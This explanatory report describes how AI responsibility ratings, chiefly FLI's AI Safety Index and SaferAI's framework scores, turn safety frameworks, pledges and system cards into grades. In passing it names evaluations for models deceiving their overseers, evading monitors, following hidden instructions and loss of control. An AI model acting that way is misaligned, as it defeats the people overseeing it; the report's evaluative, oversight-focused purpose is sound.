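# The source documents behind ratings of AI companies' responsibility

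## What do AI responsibility ratings measure, and which documents do they use?

AI responsibility ratings are published comparisons of AI companies' safety, transparency, human rights or environmental conduct. Most are scorecards that give each company a grade or percentage. The raters are organisations or research teams that score companies against published criteria. They generally cannot inspect a company's offices, question its staff or test its unreleased systems, so they rely on source documents, the texts and records they cite as evidence for a score. Companies write most of these documents themselves.

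Some of these documents are specific to the AI industry. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a company's report on one model at release, covering tests, risks and safeguards. Raters also read sustainability reports, human rights policies, executives' public statements and statutory disclosures, which companies must by law publish or file with an authority. When public material is not enough, some raters ask for a company submission, which is either a completed survey or a report the company prepares at the rater's request.

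Raters turn this material into scores using indicators, which are individual scored questions, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy. For each edition, the rater also sets an evidence window, the period from which it accepts documents, and disregards anything later. Reliability is how consistently different scorers give the same score to the same evidence. Validity is how well a score reflects what it claims to measure, such as safe conduct. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten scorers may all agree that a company has published a whistleblowing policy, but their agreement doesn't show what happens to an employee who uses it.

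### Who makes the ratings, and who uses them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from transformative technologies, asks a panel of outside experts twice a year to grade leading AI companies. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026, and the institute's home page still listed it as the current one in early December. The institute wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies and to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The grades therefore come mostly from people who already consider the danger grave.

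SaferAI, a France-based nonprofit, has a narrower focus. It reviews companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Close review matters because new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve of them. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence for one part of the AI Safety Index, but FLI's own panel does the scoring, so when the two raters agree about a framework, their judgments are only partly independent.

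Academics produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build AI products. The index measures how much a company discloses, from the sources of its training data to the effects of its models on the economy, rather than how well the company behaves. In principle, a developer that publishes an unflattering fact about itself can outscore one that withholds a favorable one.

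Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch as a personal project, comparing public information about AI companies with a list of actions that would make catastrophe less likely. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are out of date. When introducing the redesigned scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted to some discomfort with the numbers and described the scorecard as mostly "a collection of information". One reader asked in reply what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, a question about validity that one could ask any rater here.

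Ranking Digital Rights judges large technology and telecommunications companies by international human rights standards. Its *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) describes an assessment of more than 300 aspects of company policy on governance, freedom of expression and privacy. The assessment covers AI mainly through how companies treat users, for instance when they train models on personal data and offer no way to opt out. The organisation spent two years under the World Benchmarking Alliance before becoming independent again, in April 2026 according to Altiorem's *Ranking Digital Rights*. Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* announced a new programme on the companies that supply generative AI. The organisation's newest index, from June 2026, covers telecommunications companies, so the 2025 edition is the relevant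 one for AI developers.

According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the World Benchmarking Alliance has assessed the 2,000 companies it considers the world's most influential. Its Digital Inclusion Benchmark scores 200 technology companies on 15 indicators, with ethical AI as one of several themes alongside cybersecurity and children's rights. The Alliance and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also publish *Greening Digital Companies 2026* (2026), which covers the emissions and climate commitments of 200 digital companies.

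Environmental, social and governance (ESG) raters sell investors assessments of listed companies in every industry, and they treat an AI developer as one technology stock among many. A-Team Insight reported that large asset owners and managers, including the Church Commissioners for England and Aviva Investors, were organising to press data providers and proxy advisers (firms that recommend how shareholders should vote) for clearer information on human rights.

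| Rater | What the score concerns | Documents the rater accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Safety practices of nine AI companies | System cards, safety frameworks, policies, research papers, blog posts, interviews and testimony; survey answers; outside benchmarks, news reports and other researchers' assessments |
| SaferAI | Risk management as set out in safety frameworks | Published safety frameworks |
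| Wan and colleagues, FMTI | How much 13 developers disclose | Reports that companies prepare for the index; information that the team gathers itself |
| Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch (to September 2025) | Steps against catastrophic risk | Public information about company actions |
| Ranking Digital Rights | Governance, freedom of expression and privacy | Companies' published policies and disclosures |
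| World Benchmarking Alliance, Digital Inclusion Benchmark | Digital inclusion, with ethical AI as one theme | Information already public, or that companies can make public |
| ESG raters | Environmental, social and governance conduct or risk | Mainly the reports, policies and filings of listed companies |

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) allows a company to engage with the assessors and appeal its results, but the evidence must be public or able to be made public. Readers can therefore, at least in principle, check a score against the same evidence.

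Investors' use of the ratings is the easiest to count. The World Benchmarking Alliance reported that by November 2025, 64 investors with USD 11.3 trillion in assets under management were pressing technology companies on ethical AI, in a campaign that grew out of its benchmark. Legislators have used ratings too. Wan and colleagues trace the influence of FMTI's first edition in the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and in a bill before the US Congress. Journalists report the rankings. Companies also pay some attention to them, though the evidence for this comes largely from the raters. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered it.

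### Promises, accounts, measurements and outside evidence

A system card may contain a test result, a description of how staff ran the test, and a commitment to repeat it. Each supports a different conclusion, so it is more useful to sort the individual passages a rater cites than to sort documents by title alone.

Safety frameworks consist largely of promises about future conduct. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, as one typical element, a commitment to halt a model's development if worrying capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are ready. A rater can conclude from such a commitment that the company has told the public what to expect, and can hold the company to it later. The commitment doesn't show that the company has ever halted development, and the company can change it. In 2026, FLI's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had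 all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause.

An account of past practice is either true or false. OpenAI disclosed to FLI that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If the account is accurate, a rater can conclude that the company's staff used the model widely before outsiders had finished testing it. The admission is unflattering, which is some reason to believe it, whereas a company's claim that it was diligent would need more support.

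Measured results look the most solid, but raters easily misread them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 96% of single attempts at 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Another laboratory with access to the model could repeat the test. But the figure describes the model under particular conditions, and a high score here means greater capacity for harm. Anthropic's decision to run the test and publish the result may count in its favor. Anthropic also acknowledged that the latest models score close to the maximum on tests of this type, so the figure has limited use even as a measure of capability.

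Outside evidence comes from sources the company does not control, such as journalists, courts, former employees, and independent laboratories. It is especially useful because it can contradict the company's own account. FLI's reviewers thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down because it was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism, which they could not have learned from the policy itself. However, outside evidence exists only where somebody has looked, so a company may have a clean record simply because it attracts little scrutiny.

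### One indicator from system card to overall grade

For its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. It chose them mainly for the capability of their models, with at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The edition has 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (six), Current Harms (nine), Information Sharing (ten), Safety Frameworks (four), Governance and Accountability (four), and Existential Safety (four), which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The evidence window closed on June 3, 2026.

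FLI's staff gathered the evidence mainly through desk research, using the same search protocols for every company. They preferred primary documents to reporting about them, but used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. They also used benchmark results from outside laboratories and survey answers from the five companies that completed a survey. For context, they included material on Chinese regulation and on laws in the European Union and three US states. FLI told its reviewers that it set no threshold for any grade.

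For example, the indicator "dangerous capability evaluations" covers whether a company systematically tests its models before release for abilities that could cause grave harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, attacking computer networks, automating AI research or deceiving their overseers. The evidence comes from system cards. Anthropic devoted about ten pages of its card for Claude Opus 4.7 to biological and chemical weapons, and FLI's staff condensed them into one cell of the grading sheet. They recorded that Anthropic released the same version it had tested, that nine biology and two chemistry experts probed the model, and that Anthropic judged it capable enough to need strong safeguards but below the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons.

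The neighbouring cells differ greatly in substance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind's system card referred readers to a fuller report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, and FLI used both. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 included two benchmarks on cyber risk but no risk level. Z.ai published a hacking score for GLM-5, 43.2% on a test called CyberGym, but FLI's staff noted that the company had presented it as a product capability, unrelated to any risk assessment. The sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek and Mistral in every risk area.

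Seven reviewers then received the sheets. Each reviewer reads all six indicators in the Risk Assessment domain and gives each company one letter grade for the domain. Individual indicators, such as dangerous capability evaluations, are not scored separately, which departs from the usual meaning of an indicator. FLI sets no fixed weights within a domain, and not every reviewer grades every domain. The link between evidence and grade is visible mainly in the written remarks. It is fairly clear for xAI, which received a D- in the domain. Its sheet has no entry for automated AI research, and one reviewer complained of "gaping holes" that included this one. The link is less clear for OpenAI, whose sheet has no entry for manipulation tests, yet two reviewers singled the company out for the broadest coverage of risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+.

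FLI then converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C+ is 2.3 and so on), averages them to get a score for each domain, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Every domain counts equally, so raising a company's Risk Assessment score by one full letter adds about 0.17 to its total. The actual weight of each indicator is unknown, but if a reviewer weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, dangerous capability evaluations would account for 1/36 of that reviewer's overall assessment, each indicator in the smaller Safety Frameworks domain for 1/24, and each in Information Sharing for 1/60.

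Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), Meta with 1.32 (D+), Z.ai with 0.88 (D-) and Alibaba Cloud with 0.87 (D-). xAI at 0.65, DeepSeek at 0.47 and Mistral at 0.33 all failed. FLI's report gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text. The C fits the scale better, because a C+ begins at 2.3 and FLI evidently rounds down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ for a score closer to a B-. Mistral objected to the index's approach, telling Axios that it penalises companies that publish their models for others to run and modify, when the businesses that deploy such models can build in the safety controls they need. This challenge to the index's validity has some force for safeguards that a deploying business can add, but less for dangerous capability evaluations, which a developer can carry out and publish before it releases a model in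 any form.

Outsiders cannot calculate the reliability of these grades because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. A C+ could reflect broad agreement or the average of very different grades. The grades' validity depends partly on whether companies report truthfully. FLI says that it cannot independently verify their claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. In the example above, FLI's staff make this assumption at the start, when they copy Anthropic's account of its own tests into the grading sheet, and neither the reviewers' expertise nor the averaging removes it later. Companies also rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so FLI does not grade that protection and looks instead at how companies assess the cyber risks their models create.

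## What can a safety framework or a public pledge tell a rater?

The promises in a safety framework are mostly conditional. A company names a dangerous ability that its models might acquire, sets a threshold for it, and promises to put safeguards in place before releasing or further developing a model that crosses the threshold. A company that signs a pledge to a government makes similar promises, in the same wording as its competitors. A rater can learn from either text how much the company has promised and whether an outsider could tell if it broke a promise.

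### What companies put in their frameworks

The first of these policies was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The people who developed the idea hoped it would create urgency, because a company that had publicly called a kind of model unsafe without certain protections would have to build those protections or go without the model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts for policymakers, says that twelve companies had published frameworks by November 2025 and that implementation was mixed.

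Most of the frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI itself. Their thresholds vary considerably in precision. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI is met when a generational advance, such as the one from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Somebody with access to OpenAI's development records could check this. Most companies instead use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", without explaining how much help a model must give a person who wants to cause harm for the uplift to be meaningful.

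The safeguards include containment measures, which protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Deployment measures, such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring use, guard against misuse. Assurance processes are meant to show that a model will not cause harm even if it is able to. Companies write most precisely about containment, probably because they can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, and least precisely about assurance, which is still largely a research problem. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists schedules for testing models, internal and external oversight, and procedures for updating the policy. Frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. The paper notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific to particular domains and do not concentrate solely on catastrophes.

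### How SaferAI turns wording into a percentage

SaferAI groups its 65 criteria (its term for indicators) into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would lead it to act. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks on them, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits. Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. SaferAI adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and deliberately set the standard above current practice in AI.

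Each criterion receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework scores 0% if it omits the subject of the criterion, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 50% if it covers it decently but leaves important gaps. A company that writes "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one that writes "we will" take it, because one purpose of a framework is to let outsiders know in advance what the company will do. On some criteria, a company can make up for loose promises by letting outside auditors verify its practice.

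The scale's wording is less careful than its design. A company earns 90% only if its implementation appears "complete, robust, and mature", but the scorers have read only the framework. Following that wording, Semafor told readers that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way, which nobody could determine from a framework.

One researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions, and a second did it for governance. Two others then checked the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The team published more than 100,000 words of reasoning, so readers can see which sentence led to each score and dispute the decision. But outsiders cannot calculate the reliability of the scores, because the team produced one agreed set rather than several independent ones.

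Risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, is a good example of how the scoring works. SaferAI's ideal tolerance combines a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as a chance below 1% of more than $500 million in economic damage a year. The scorers first check whether the company describes its tolerance, even if only in words, for every risk it covers. xAI's framework sets its tolerance at harm from weapons of mass destruction, or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure, that kills over a hundred people or costs more than $1 billion. xAI scored 50% because it specified this harm but set no tolerance for losing control of a model.

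The scorers then look for a probability, and xAI gives none. A company that would accept a one-in-ten chance each year of killing a hundred people could have written that sentence, and so could a company that would accept a one-in-a-million chance. No company met this part of the criterion. OpenAI received 10% for putting rough numbers on severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions), but it gave no probability either. Finally, the scorers look for how the company chose its tolerance, such as by taking outside advice, and almost every company received zero for this. Overall, xAI scored 13% for risk tolerance, behind Meta at 22% and OpenAI at 16%. Meta led because it describes catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each of its risk domains.

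*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that established industries decide explicitly how much risk is tolerable, whereas AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. Many also rely on marginal risk, the difference in risk from a baseline that each company chooses for itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that AI companies, unlike the aviation and nuclear power industries, typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. One reason may be that nobody has a settled way to estimate the yearly probability of, say, an AI-assisted biological attack. SaferAI concedes that the necessary methods may not exist yet. A low mark for risk tolerance is therefore weaker evidence of negligence than a low mark for internal audit, which banks have practised for a long time. The missing tolerance still matters to a rater, because no later test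 or accident can show that a company exceeded a limit it never stated.

SaferAI finished scoring the twelve frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The results were as follows.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
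| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
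| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that has copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion. (The summary of SaferAI's study gives its score as 54%, but 51% is consistent with the four dimensions.) Each of these provisions already exists in some company's framework, so impossible standards cannot explain all of the low scores. The imaginary company scores 75% in governance, where the median is 20%, so companies could copy much of what SaferAI wants from existing frameworks. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company scores only 28%.

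A better-scoring framework does not necessarily come from a more careful company. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the frontier of the industry. SaferAI suggests that such companies may feel less pressure to carry out what they write, which would make it easier for them to promise a lot. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that placed third, so that framework is likely to fit SaferAI's criteria.

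Small differences in score deserve little weight. SaferAI's study gives OpenAI's governance score as 35% in one place and 39% in another, and G42's as 38% and 42%, while Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI is only one point.

### Why SaferAI reads nothing but frameworks

The first edition of SaferAI's ratings, in October 2024, also counted system cards and research papers. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, later explained that Google scored comparatively low, despite some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. Under the new, narrower rules, research outside the framework could not make up for that.

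One reason to rely on a framework rather than a system card or paper is that a framework commits a company to continuing practices, while a card or paper may record something it did once. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to discover faults not listed in advance. If the company's current framework does not mention the practice, a rater cannot tell whether it continued. This is a good reason to distrust an old paper, but not to ignore the system card for a company's newest model, which may well be more recent than the framework. Frameworks also change, and companies have rewritten several of them within a year or two.

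SaferAI also argues that companies publish very different amounts, so counting everything would favor the larger ones. Rating only the frameworks reduces the advantage of a large company with a large documentation department but doesn't remove it, because writing more within a framework also helps. Amazon earned the best mark for containment, 74%, with nearly three pages on encryption and other security measures, many of them taken from its cloud business. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and received 0%.

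The most convincing argument for leaving out system cards is consistency, since the cards differ in depth even between models from the same company. SaferAI chose rigor over breadth. A small team can compare a little over a hundred pages of frameworks line by line, but it could hardly do the same with every card and paper in the industry. Still, if a company tests one model closely and the next barely at all, that is evidence of how it manages risk. A rater could keep that evidence, with moderate extra work, by reading only the card for each company's most capable model. SaferAI's ratings are a fairly clean measure of written commitments, but treating them as ratings of risk management requires assuming that companies' practice matches those commitments.

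SaferAI acknowledges that the assumption may lead it to underrate a company whose practices are better than its documents suggest, or overrate one whose practices are worse. Its example of the latter is xAI, which promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a system card. On underrating, SaferAI replies that its criteria cover things companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a fair way to judge a document, but it won't satisfy an investor who wants to know which of two companies is more careful.

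There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, because companies' incentives differ and change. Where a law makes a company liable for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a motive to remove specific promises. If they do, the company loses marks whether or not its practice changes. Where nobody enforces the promises, a published rating rewards companies for adding more, and SaferAI warns that some may do so only for their reputation. Outsiders have seldom checked which companies keep their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this partly to most frameworks being new, and partly to scarce public information and a lack of standardised audits.

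Even a company that keeps every promise may have promised the wrong things. SaferAI scores whether a framework includes a process but cannot judge from the text whether the process is any good. A company can earn marks for a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for hiring an auditor who lacks expertise.

### How revisions change the evidence

Companies revise their frameworks so often that a score means little without a version number. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it on February 24, 2026 with version 3.0, the fifth version in under two and a half years, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, five weeks after the Future of Life Institute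 stopped collecting evidence for its summer index.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI had to decide which to treat as the company's framework, and kept to version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. That choice gives Anthropic credit for its fullest set of promises. But Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and a rater more interested in legal obligations might have chosen the compliance framework. Raters also can't tell from a change to one document whether Anthropic has changed the other.

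xAI's revision shows what a rater can miss by reading only the latest version. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds and committed the company to letting outside experts test its safeguards. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. In August it published the final framework, without those thresholds. It had also replaced "would" with "may" in several places. In the draft, xAI undertook to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and in the final version this became "we may notify". The texts do not reveal whether xAI relaxed its actual practice. But a rater who has kept both knows that the company dropped a threshold the month after releasing a model that had crossed it.

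SaferAI lowered several of Google DeepMind's marks after the company revised its safety framework in September 2025, a revision announced under the title "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". The earlier version had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, with doubling the pace of 2020–2024 as its example. The new one refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced three named internal councils that helped oversee the policy with an "appropriate governance function". It had promised to update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use, but now wrote that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". An overall score can stay the same even when a framework changes in these ways. SaferAI gave the company 20% in July 2025 and 20% again after the revision, either because the losses were too small to move a rounded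 total or because gains on other criteria offset them.

SaferAI could not find a clear justification for some of these changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. It acknowledges that the companies may have learned that their original commitments were badly designed, but without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, an outsider cannot tell learning from backsliding.

Anthropic made larger changes in February 2026 and explained them at length. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts the company's original promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 no longer commits Anthropic to pause on its own. Even before that, version 2.2 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without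 equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. SaferAI had scored the commitment to pause at 50%.

Anthropic's main justification is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so one company's restraint may achieve little. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also wrote that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It does not consider the old policy a failure, pointing out that it put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, that some other companies adopted similar defenses against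 biological weapons, and that governments in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks.

Critics can agree that the problem is collective and still object to the remedy. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines clauses that let a company judge its risk against its rivals' risk. It warns that one defecting company could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once, or that small increases in risk could accumulate unnoticed. It recommends much more analysis and public discussion before anyone accepts this approach as a best practice.

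Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would not make the world safer, and a rater cannot settle that question. But a rater can see that making the promise depend on competitors makes it harder to check. To catch Anthropic breaking its original promise, an outsider had to establish that a model had reached a threshold, that the safeguards were not ready, and that work had continued. When the promise depends on competitors, the outsider must also know what their models can do and how well they protect them. The newer versions partly make up for this by providing for Risk Reports, with rules on publication, redaction and outside review. These reports could give raters accounts of actual practice, which a framework seldom contains. A rater that reads only frameworks would give credit for the promise of these reports without reading them.

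SaferAI's scoring shows that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the other three companies that the Future of Life Institute found to have retreated, also had ways out of their pause commitments. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest threshold but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta would stop only if a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an equally dangerous model from a competitor might remove the obligation. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision allowed it to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of its competitors. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has defended such flexibility in general terms, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

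How much a revision should lower a company's rating depends on what frameworks are for. If they are meant to help companies learn, a company that discovers a badly placed threshold ought to move it. If they are meant to hold companies to account, raters need the old text, the new text and the reason for the change. Raters could also score how well the company explains the change, and Anthropic would do considerably better on this than xAI.

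### Pledges to governments

Pledges avoid one difficulty with frameworks because every company that signs agrees to the same wording. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, and labelling AI-generated content. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies complied.

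*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, taking the text of each from the commitments themselves, which meant 480 decisions in all. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators, which covered whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. The team collected policies, system cards, blog posts and similar documents published through December 31, 2024, and used an AI search service to look for any it had missed. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

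OpenAI came first with 83%. The average was 52%, and Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area by far was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had deliberately disclosed, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company could control its score by deciding what to publish. But only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and the researchers acknowledge that a company could fulfill the other seven privately and still score zero on them. This is most likely with the commitment to secure model weights, since a company has good reason not to describe its defenses to potential thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to protect. The 17% is therefore good evidence that the public could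 not verify the commitment, but not that the weights were insecure.

High scores also need careful reading, because a company that published safety research in 2024 might have done so without any pledge, and the study cannot show whether the pledge made a difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they have done, partly to make clear what they changed because of the commitments. They also found that earlier signatories tended to score higher. This may partly be because the first seven had about 17 months to produce evidence before the window closed, while Apple, which signed later, had about five. The first group also included several of the largest developers, which publish more anyway.

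A pledge can also oblige companies to write a framework. An earlier scoring by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge compared companies' policies with practices drawn up by the UK government. Google DeepMind scored 75%, losing points mainly because it was "currently preparing" its approach to more powerful models and had not published it. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to finish such work and publish it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes the pledge, which required them to "set out thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

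The twelve companies in SaferAI's table kept their promise to publish a framework. When SaferAI completed its study in early 2026, six other signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework. A rater who penalises broken promises would therefore mark Mistral below DeepSeek, although neither had a framework and only Mistral had promised one. A rater who gives every company without a framework the same score avoids punishing companies for making commitments, but also lets signatories break them without an extra penalty.

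Publishing a framework was the easier half of the promise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can claim to meet commitments similar to its competitors' while justifying whatever pace of release it prefers. SaferAI scored all twelve companies below 25% on how well they defined tolerable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. On a yes/no indicator for publishing a framework, Cohere and Anthropic would both receive full marks. If the indicator instead required a verifiable statement of how much risk is too much, which is close to what the Seoul wording called for, none of the twelve would clearly pass.

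## What can a system card tell a rater?

A system card covers one finished model and is usually where a company publishes the results of its safety tests, whereas a safety framework describes what the company intends to do about future models. SaferAI does not use system cards in its ratings, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes its evidence on dangerous capabilities from them.

System cards grew out of a proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, in a paper posted in 2018 and presented at a conference in January 2019, to attach a page or two to every trained model stating what it was for and how accurately it worked for different groups of people. They were thinking of programs that detect smiles in photographs or abusive comments online, which can work well on average and badly for a minority. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was mainly about what people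 might do with a very general model, and it described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from it.

Some cards are now as long as books. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has more than 210 pages. OpenAI tends to publish less. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the major cards, called one of OpenAI's cards "a light read" that lacked many things Anthropic includes.

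### The parts of a current card

Anthropic's September card is a useful one to go through because the company's November card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follows nearly the same order. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. A rater has to note which of the two Anthropic tested in each part, since a result for Mythos may not describe what ordinary users get.

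| Part of the card | Approximate pages | Main contents | What a rater could score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Kinds of training data, web crawling, policy on crowd workers | Disclosure of data and labour |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Tests related to chemical and biological weapons and to automated AI research | Dangerous capability evaluations; whether the company applies its framework |
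| Cyber | 14 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws; strength of safeguards | Dangerous capability evaluations; protection against misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Answers to harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | Current harms |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of AI agents; resistance to hidden instructions | Protection against misuse |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | Misconduct in audits, training and internal use; honesty; ability to evade monitors | Tests for loss of control; reporting of incidents |
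| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and wellbeing | Nothing in FLI's six domains |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science and office work | Disclosure of capabilities |

How much credit a rater gives a passage often depends on the wording of the indicator. Anthropic writes that it trained the model on "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", other datasets and synthetic data. That is enough for an indicator on the kinds of data a company uses, but not for one on the specific datasets. Similarly, Anthropic describes a policy of hiring crowd workers only through platforms that share its belief in fair compensation, but it does not state what the workers earn.

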